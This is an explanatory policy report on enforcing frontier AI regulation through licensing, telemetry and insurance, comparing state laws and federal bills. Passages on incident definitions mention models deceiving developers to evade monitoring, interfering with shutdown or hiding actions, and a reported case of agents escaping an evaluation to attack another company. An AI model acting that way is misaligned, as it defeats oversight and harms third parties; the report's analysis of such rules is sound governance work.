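# Enforcing frontier AI rules through licensing, telemetry and insurance

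## What it takes to enforce a rule on frontier AI

Frontier AI regulation applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law since September 2025. The three laws require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous events, and they provide for fines. None requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model.

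A licensing system would make it unlawful to train or release a covered model without a licence, and a regulator could refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Telemetry and compulsory insurance could support licensing. Telemetry is data that equipment or software records and automatically sends to an outside party, in this case the regulator. Compulsory insurance would require developers to buy cover for the harm their models might cause, so that they pay something for the risk before any accident happens.

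### What the rules apply to

An AI model contains a very large number of weights, which are numerical parameters that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts those weights using a body of data. Engineers measure the amount of arithmetic this takes, called training computation, in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other people can build many applications on. Most people in the field use the term this way, but it makes a poor legal test because nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists, and the frontier moves every few months. Legislators have therefore turned to compute thresholds,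 which impose legal duties above a set amount of training computation. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to plan for replacing the metric as well as the number. Compute thresholds are imperfect because a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model and stay under the threshold.

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The same wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's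 RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. According to an overview on Mondaq, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold doesn't change, a regulator set up to watch a few companies could have much more work within four years.

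Release, which the statutes call deployment, means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside evaluator for testing does not count. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, before or without a public release. The distinction matters for enforcement because anyone can see a public release, but outsiders can't see the machines used for training and internal deployment.

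### Four tasks

Suppose a legislature forbids companies to release a frontier model until it has passed a safety test. For the ban to have any effect, someone has to find out which companies it covers, see what they do, decide whether they have broken the rule, and impose a consequence if they have. If any of these steps fails, the rule is ineffective, so a regulator needs both data on what companies do and the power to punish them.

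Licensing is the main way to find the covered companies, because anyone who wants to train or release a covered model has to apply, which gives the regulator a list. Companies that do not apply are harder to find, though telemetry from chips or data centres might reveal a large undeclared training run. Insurance does little to find them, since a company that hides from the regulator is unlikely to buy the compulsory policy.

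Telemetry matters most for seeing what companies do. A licence can be conditional on the company supplying data, which gives the regulator a reason to act when the data stop. Insurers also have a reason to monitor companies, because they lose money on careless clients, but what they learn goes to the regulator only if the law or the policy provides for it.

None of the three instruments determines whether a company has broken the rule. Telemetry supplies evidence that somebody still has to interpret. A licence can change who has to prove the case. The applicant must first show that it meets the standard, and doubt counts against it, whereas under an ordinary prohibition the state must show that the company did wrong. An insurer estimates how much a client is likely to cost, which can be a lot even if the client obeys the law.

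A regulator can respond to a breach by refusing, suspending or withdrawing a licence. An insurer can raise the premium or end cover, and if cover is a condition of the licence, a developer that loses cover also loses the right to operate. Telemetry imposes no consequence.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will comply for fear of the penalty when

p × S > g

where p is the chance of being caught, S is the sanction and g is the gain from the breach.

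A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $50 billion a year could be fined at most $1.5 billion in a country that caps fines at 3% of turnover, the EU's cap for general-purpose models. If the regulator catches half of all breaches, the expected fine for a breach is at most $750 million, and less if the regulator reserves the maximum for the worst cases.

Now suppose the breach is releasing a model three months early, without the tests that the law requires. The company turns over $12.5 billion in a quarter, so the fine stops deterring it once the early release is worth more than $750 million in extra profit, or 6% of that turnover. A company whose main rival is about to release a model of its own could easily gain that much. Better detection can't fully solve this problem. If the head start is worth $2 billion, a company that is certain to be caught still gains $500 million after paying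 the fine.

The calculation changes when S is the loss of the right to operate. Suppose the regulator can suspend the company's licence for a year, and the company would forgo $20 billion in profits, equal to 40% of its turnover. With the same 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is $10 billion. To deter a breach worth $2 billion, the regulator needs to catch only slightly more than one in ten such breaches.

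That result depends on the company believing the threat, and it may not, because suspending the model would also harm any hospitals, businesses and government departments that rely on it. If the company expects the regulator to suspend the model in only one proven case out of ten, the expected loss drops from $10 billion to $1 billion, and the early release is profitable again. To deter the company in this example, the regulator has to be ready to act in more than one proven case out of five. A smaller sanction could deter more than a ruinous one if officials are more willing to use it.

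A licence also affects the other two terms. Anybody can observe the release of an unlicensed model, so p is close to one for public release, though not necessarily for a secret training run. A regulator that can halt the release within days reduces g, because the company loses most of the three months it hoped to gain. Developers owe an insurance premium whether or not they are caught breaking a rule, so if careless developers are charged more, carelessness is expensive even where p is low. Insurance also makes liability somewhat effective against companies that could never pay the full damages themselves.

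The condition covers only compliance out of fear. According to Mondaq, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the three states' requirements, well before that law could have penalized it. Companies also comply to protect their reputations and keep customers, and some of their managers believe in the rules. The formula is most useful when those motives no longer keep a company compliant and a competitor is about to get ahead.

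### The baseline in three states

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, then replaced most of its text with an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed by late March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, after votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). As of October 2026, only California's law is in force.

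| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included | Same | Same |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
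| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The statutes mainly require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, and large developers must send summaries of their assessments of those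 risks to the state.

A company that departs from its own framework commits a violation. This gives the framework legal weight, but it also means that the company writes much of the standard by which the state will judge it. The more a developer promises, the more legal exposure it takes on. The bans on materially false statements about catastrophic risk do not solve this problem, because a promise can be vague without being false.

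Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its release, so the state can learn of a model at the same time as the public. There is no waiting period in which an official could object.

Incident reports come later still, on deadlines that differ between the states. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which involve harm that has already happened: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which can arise before anyone is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

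California and New York will therefore depend on companies for most of their information. California also protects employees who report dangers or violations, as does Illinois. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's final RAISE Act omits such protection, along with the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

Illinois has gone furthest in checking compliance. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but let developers require that auditors read the materials on the premises and restrict their note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviation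 and assesses its internal controls. This is a real improvement on self-reporting, but the auditor checks only compliance with the Act's framework and disclosure duties, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

The fines are small by the standard of the deterrence condition. The hypothetical developer above takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. California would have to prove about 2,000 separate violations for the fines to outweigh a gain of $2 billion, and the statute does not define how many violations a single lapse counts as. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%. Before that, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million, and each later one $30 million. Even the old fines would have been minor for a company the size of the hypothetical developer.

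In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so the chance of a penalty depends on one office's budget and priorities. Developers below the $500 million revenue line must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the clauses that set the fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little could train a model above the threshold, fail to report an incident and owe no fine under those clauses.

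New York and Illinois do have one provision that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the state publishes a list of those who have filed. This helps identify the companies covered, at least among those willing to come forward. But neither statute lets officials reject a complete statement because they think the model is dangerous, and the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

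## What counts as a licence, and what could be licensed

A permission counts as a licence if the law forbids the activity without it, the holder must meet certain conditions, and the authority that grants it can withdraw it. Banks in the EU need a licence of this kind, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and their supervisors can revoke it.

The prohibition on operating without a licence lets an official stop an unlicensed company without proving that it has harmed anyone. The conditions let a regulator obtain things the company would rather not give, such as data or access to its staff. The power to withdraw the licence can give those conditions more force than a fine would.

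Several weaker instruments resemble a licence. Under a notification rule, a company can go ahead as soon as it has told the authority. Registration puts the company on a list, as the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois do. An audit checks a company's conduct against a standard, but the consequences of failing depend on a separate rule. Voluntary certification shows customers that a firm has met a standard, but firms without the certificate can still trade. An outright ban also differs from a licence, because nobody can apply for permission to do what it forbids.

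A scheme's name is a poor guide to its type. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two AI auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The one called a registration law is closer to licensing.

SB 813 is a voluntary certification scheme. It creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that a state agency designates as expert in assessing AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating these organizations and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An organization's fee may not depend on its findings, and the agency must consider conflicts of interest, misstatements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity when it decides whether to end a designation. Auditors can work without being designated, and developers don't have to hire a designated organization,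 or undergo any audit, to develop or deploy AI. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, described the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer may still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim for harm can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive.

AB 1405 goes further by allowing only auditors registered with the same agency to offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law, starting January 1, 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must keep their records for ten years and may not audit their own work. They may not staff an audit with anyone who held a responsible job in the same area at the client within the past 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor for a violation after giving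 written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

All three marks are present, so this registration is a licence, though an easy one to get. Auditors register by paying a fee and supplying information about themselves and their methods, and the law doesn't require an exam. Developers need no permission under AB 1405, and SB 53 doesn't require them to hire an auditor.

### What could be licensed

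Proposals to license frontier AI differ mainly in what the licence would permit. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the work into three stages, each with its own licence: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need a second to train a frontier model there, and then a third to offer the finished model to customers. A legislature could also issue a single licence at the start and attach duties to it for every later stage. Or it could license only the release, and refuse permission if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

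Data centres are the easiest of these to find, because frontier training takes a huge number of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies. He suggests that governments make access to the latest chips conditional on accepting oversight, so that a company that refused would lack both the permission and the means to train.

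*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the advocacy group ControlAI, would require a "compute licence" for any cloud provider or data centre operating above 10^17 FLOP per second. Licensees would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. This limit applies to computing speed, whereas the thresholds in the state laws apply to the total number of operations. At that speed, a data centre would need a little over three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the licence would cover many centres that could not train a frontier model alone in a useful time. A low limit makes sense if developers might spread a run over several sites, but it gives the regulator many more licensees to watch. The operator of a data centre also can't easily know how dangerous a customer's model will be, so a licence for the site is most useful as a way of enforcing some other licence that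 the customer has to hold.

A training licence applies before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for wanting one as well as a release licence. Someone may steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and test them on a small scale, so a model can have effects well before it goes on the market. And some models never go on the market, because the developer uses them to produce something else, such as intellectual property. Anderljung and colleagues suggest conditions that a company could meet before training starts, such as protecting against theft, keeping a register of safety incidents and assessing the risks before each new run. They cite US precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate for testing, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

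Belfield describes a gradual route to such a licence. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned frontier run. As models became more capable, regulators would require a risk assessment before the run, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Eventually the regulator would have to approve each run, and would do so only if satisfied that the risks were low. Only this last step creates a licence, but the earlier ones would give officials practice in reading the evidence before they had to make decisions worth billions of dollars. ControlAI would skip the earlier steps and require a licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would need a plan for shutting down a system that turned out to pose an unacceptable risk.

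A release licence is the most familiar kind, and Anderljung and colleagues compare it to the approval a drug needs before sale. The developer would have to show that the model met safety standards, and would keep the licence only while the model continued to meet them. The model is finished by this stage and can be tested. In Belfield's version, a regulator dissatisfied with the results could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so a refusal need not be final. Smith would also require developers to monitor the model after release, because he expects tests to miss some dangers. ControlAI adds an "application licence" for companies that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if their changes do not significantly increase its capability.

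A government could instead license the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier rules should apply to large developers rather than to particular models, because some serious risks don't come from the properties of any one model. A developer might guard an algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, and the combination could be as dangerous as one large model. In their sample wording, the rules cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

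They also compare banks with drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it, so the developer has to keep monitoring it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on licensing. They want to settle whom the rules should cover, and they list possible duties ranging from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of a nuclear plant. Their argument also applies to licences, though. A company licence would be attractive because the regulator could attach conditions to everything the developer does. But suspending it would stop harmless products along with dangerous ones, so officials would be even more reluctant to do it than to suspend a single model.

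### Why compute thresholds go out of date

A licence for training or release needs a rule about which models it covers, and most of the laws and proposals so far use a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan use an earlier California bill, SB 1047, to show how quickly a threshold can become outdated. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1. Its improvement came from reinforcement learning and from working through a question before answering, rather than from a much larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

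The three state laws partly deal with this problem by counting the computation used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with that of the original training run. They don't count the computation a model uses to answer questions, although a model often does better with more of it.

What to include in the total is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should cover computation used to generate training data or repeated after a failed run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate its training data. The total exceeds 10^26 only if generating the data counts. Two states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether the model needs a licence.

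A threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. In 2024, Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 2,000 times the American threshold, was possible by 2030. If he is right and the threshold stays the same, models far behind the frontier will need the same permission as frontier models. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold as training runs grow, but training could become more efficient at the same time, which would be a reason to lower it. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, but the legislature still has to pass each change.

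Regulators could drop the proxy and require a licence for any model with dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities, and the public currently relies on developers to find them. It may also be impossible to determine whether a model has these capabilities until training is complete, which is too late for a training licence.

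A test based on spending should go out of date more slowly, because the list of companies at the frontier changes less often than their models do. It would also cover well-funded start-ups that fall below the revenue threshold in the state laws. Companies might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat linked companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a split would be obvious in so small an industry. A more serious problem is that a company with a modest budget might build a dangerous model by following methods the leaders had already worked out. If that became common, the spending test would miss much of the risk, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer.

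### The case for approval in advance

Ordinary enforcement punishes a company after it has broken a rule. To justify making the company wait for permission instead, a supporter of licensing needs four premises:

1. A frontier model could do grave harm that nobody can undo.
2. Tests or other evidence can reveal the danger before the harm occurs.
3. A regulator can judge that evidence.
4. The harm prevented is greater than the cost of delays and mistaken refusals.

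Supporters of the first premise argue that fines and damages cannot repair some kinds of harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Critics can reply that nobody has shown that current models are so dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this about the models of 2023. They thought that licensing those models might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and they would reserve licences for activities where the evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. Supporters of early regulation answer that a government can't wait for proof when the proof would be a catastrophe, and that regulation is partly meant to gather evidence. This is a good reason to require notification and testing straight away, but a weaker reason to let officials refuse licences, because that power requires some evidence about the models they would refuse.

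The second premise is probably the weakest. Smith, who supports licensing, wrote in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy", and that even leading developers discovered new capabilities after release. He proposes requiring tests throughout training and after release, and paying for research into better ones. More testing would help, but a regulator with unreliable tests will still approve some dangerous models and refuse some safe ones, and an official approval may make the public less careful.

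Some useful licence conditions don't depend on testing the model. An inspector can check whether a company protects its weights against theft, even if nobody can yet measure how dangerous the weights are. Belfield reported that, when he was writing, no company had reached level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A licensing system could start with security requirements and add capability tests as those tests improve.

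The third premise depends on recruitment. Most people who understand frontier models work in industry or universities, and officials who rely on companies to explain the technology may come to share the companies' views. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating staff, consulting independent experts and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they have regulated. Smith considers giving the work to a new agency, to the US Department of Commerce, which was already working on AI testing, or to the Department of Energy, which can draw on its national laboratories. Any of these would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Outside auditors could fill part of the gap, and California's two laws may eventually produce a supply of them, but the state has until 2028 just to write the criteria for designation.

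The fourth premise is a comparison. Approval in advance is worth having for a particular model when

q × d × H > C

where q is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe without a review, d is the share of such catastrophes that the review would prevent, H is the harm and C is the cost to society of the delay and of mistaken refusals.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and reviewing it costs society $500 million. If the review would prevent half of such catastrophes, it is worthwhile only when the harm would exceed $100 billion, a hundred times the property damage that counts as catastrophic under the state laws. If the tests are so poor that the review would prevent only one catastrophe in 20, the harm has to exceed $1 trillion. So the argument for licensing is strongest for the worst outcomes, and poorer tests leave fewer outcomes bad enough to justify it.

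Anderljung and colleagues worry that badly designed rules would slow safety research, and Smith warns that complex ones could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. There is some reason for suspicion, since Anderljung's co-authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which can afford to comply more easily than a new competitor. But *Frontier AI Regulation* openly acknowledges that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and says that governments should actively work against this.

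Supporters reply that only the largest developers would need a licence, that governments could subsidise smaller applicants, and, as Belfield argues, that compliance would cost little compared with the training run. He also expected only a few companies to carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year. That is hard to reconcile with the growth in covered models projected on Mondaq, unless the threshold rises.

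These replies address the cost of complying better than the wait for a licence. Delay hurts a challenger with one product more than an incumbent that already has licensed models on sale. A start-up exempt while small will also face its first licensing decision just as it begins to compete with the leaders. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for decisions, but that would put pressure on a regulator short of experts.

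### Five difficult cases

Licences for data centres, training runs, releases and companies can look equally strict but work very differently in practice. The table shows what each would cover in five awkward cases.

| Case | Data centre licence | Training licence | Release licence | Company licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model just under the compute threshold | Covers the site only | No | No, if it uses the same threshold | Yes, if the company spends enough |
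| Further training of a licensed model | Covers the site only | If it counts as a new run | If the result counts as a new model | Yes |
| Openly released weights | No control over copies | Conditions apply only before release | Can prevent release but not recall copies | Can punish the developer but not recall copies |
| Internal deployment only | Covers the site only | If the conditions continue after training | No | Yes |
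| Foreign developer | If it uses a domestic site | If it trains in the country | If it offers the model in the country | Difficult if it has no local business |

A model just under the threshold needs no permission, however capable it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to aim just below it, and regulators to respond with laborious investigations of training records. Under Belfield's scheme, developers of smaller models would not have to give notice of training, but the models would still be tested before release. ControlAI would ban certain capabilities in models of any size, and a developer that broke a ban could lose its licences and face prosecution. One ban is on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, frontier developers are trying to automate much of their own research, which this ban would forbid.

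Further training raises the question of how much a developer can change a model before it needs a new licence. The cumulative count in the state laws would not settle this. Requiring approval for every small adjustment would overwhelm the regulator, but requiring it for none would let a company get a licence for a modest model and then train it into a dangerous one. ControlAI's test of a significant gain in capability is sensible, but applying it requires someone to test the modified model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid defining a new model by having companies report regularly on any major new capabilities, and separately on any decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. A regulator could make those reports a condition of the licence and reopen the licence if one of them was worrying.

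Withdrawing permission has almost no effect once a model's weights have been openly released. Anyone can download and modify the model, and the copies keep working after the developer loses its licence. Approval is therefore final in practice, so the regulator has reason to demand stronger evidence than it would for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. It could also require the developer to offer the model from its own servers for a time before publishing the weights, because the developer could still fix problems found in that period. ControlAI's application licence would in principle cover the people who modify the model afterwards, but there could be thousands of them and the regulator would not know who they were.

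A release licence does not cover a model that the developer keeps for itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. A training licence could cover this only if its conditions, such as limits on which outside systems the model could connect to, still applied after training. A company licence would cover internal use from the start. Either way, the regulator would need information from inside the company.

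A country can forbid a foreign developer to offer an unlicensed model to its residents, but it can't license training that takes place abroad. If the developer rents computers from a domestic cloud company, however, the data centre's licence can require the operator to identify its customers and refuse unlicensed training runs. Belfield's scheme would also require US companies to report large foreign computing jobs in the data centres they own. For the longer term, he proposes an international agency to certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and an agreement that would stop uncertified countries from importing advanced chips. He thinks these institutions may take years or decades to build. In the meantime, a developer can train a model abroad and publish the weights online, which makes it available even in a country whose regulator has refused it a licence.

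## The regulator's powers, in law and in practice

A regulator can demand information, inspect a company, order tests, attach conditions, fine the company, suspend its activities and revoke its licence. These powers are listed roughly from least to most severe. Officials normally need little evidence to ask for a document. They normally need much more to take a product off the market, and the company gets more chances to object. In an emergency, however, officials may have to use one of their strongest powers while they still have little evidence.

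The EU already has most of these powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for the developers of such models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. The United States has no comparable federal statute, only bills.

Members of the House introduced two bills on July 23, 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set up federal safety plans, audits and emergency orders. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the government order them to do so. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Mark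 Warner's bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would give the National Security Agency access to models before their release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has sent members of Congress its own draft bill, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Information, inspections and tests

In the EU, the Commission acts through its AI Office. The office can ask a developer for the technical documents that the AI Act requires developers to keep, and for any other information the office needs to check compliance. It has to give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, but it doesn't have to suspect a breach. A developer that refuses or sends misleading answers risks a fine.

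The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security subpoena documents and make witnesses testify under oath. American courts generally enforce an agency's subpoena if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is specific enough and the information is reasonably relevant, a test that goes back to *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). This standard is low, but a company can usually gain time by refusing to comply until a court orders it to.

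Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers would collect much of the information. Each "very large" developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation with access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. These are developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months on whether the developer controls catastrophic risk well enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these verifiers would also have to judge the quality of the developer's framework.

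Verifiers would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. As in California's AB 1405, the licensing requirement would apply to auditors and not to developers. The bill would also make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Few firms might take on the work without that protection, but it removes one reason to be careful. The main remaining check on verifiers would be the Under Secretary's duty to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

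Powers of physical inspection are weaker. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't let the Commission search a developer's offices. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions on-site inspection only as a way to check that a company has carried out an order. A regulator worried about internal deployment would probably want stronger inspection powers.

After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface, or access to the source code. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance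 after a serious incident.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would go further than either. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and the U.S. Senate text sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require the model to pass the tests. It has no clause for blocking a model that does badly, no deadline for the tests and no appeal procedure of its own. A developer that had supplied everything could probably release its model before the results were in, although officials could delay it by asking for more material.

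Warner's bill would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the agency's director could then only share guidance for voluntary fixes. The firm calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Even if the NSA found a serious danger before release, the bill would give it no power to stop the developer from releasing the model.

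### Conditions and fines

A regulator can impose conditions even on a company that holds no licence. When the AI Office has a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can request measures to reduce the risk. If the developer offers commitments in talks with the office, the Commission can make them binding. In the United States, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, and could apply only until a specified safeguard was in place. An official could therefore close a model to the public but leave it running in hospitals. Companies would probably find the threat of a partial order more credible than that of a full suspension.

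The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first hear the developer and find that the developer broke its duties intentionally or negligently. The EU's courts can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The American bills count fines by the day. The maximum fine for defying an official order is $10 million per violation per day in the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day in the AI Kill Switch Act. Over 90 days, a single continuing violation would cost at most $900 million under the first bill and $1.8 billion under the second. The hypothetical developer that gains $2 billion by releasing a model three months early could therefore defy an order, be certain of getting caught, and still gain more than it paid in fines.

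The FRONTIER Act would supplement fines with prison sentences of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order or directs someone else to. An executive would have to serve that sentence personally, whereas shareholders can end up paying a fine for the executive's decision. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm, and a court can enforce an injunction much faster than it can collect a $900 million penalty.

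### Suspending and revoking

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, and a risk is imminent if it is present or impending. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement.

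The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to wait. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing inside the department. The Secretary would then have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, and rule within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To extend the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed.

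A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. Before then, no court could review the provisional order, except on a claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence, and for up to 135 days without making a second finding. This delay is defensible in a real emergency, but six weeks is a long time for a company to wait in a doubtful case while its rivals sell their products.

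The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security wider grounds for acting, but only after the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage caused by unintended behaviour would qualify, as would a model interfering with a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. The definition also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover ordinary malfunctions. An order would have to be proportionate but would have no expiry date. The company could petition within 48 hours, and if the department didn't answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

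The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming and other structured testing. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July did so during a cybersecurity evaluation, and lawyers could argue over whether a test still counts as structured testing once the agents have escaped and attacked somebody else. The bill also applies only to companies that offer their systems to third parties, so it would miss a company that used all its models only internally.

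Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model's release or use. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Outside evaluators would have to report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

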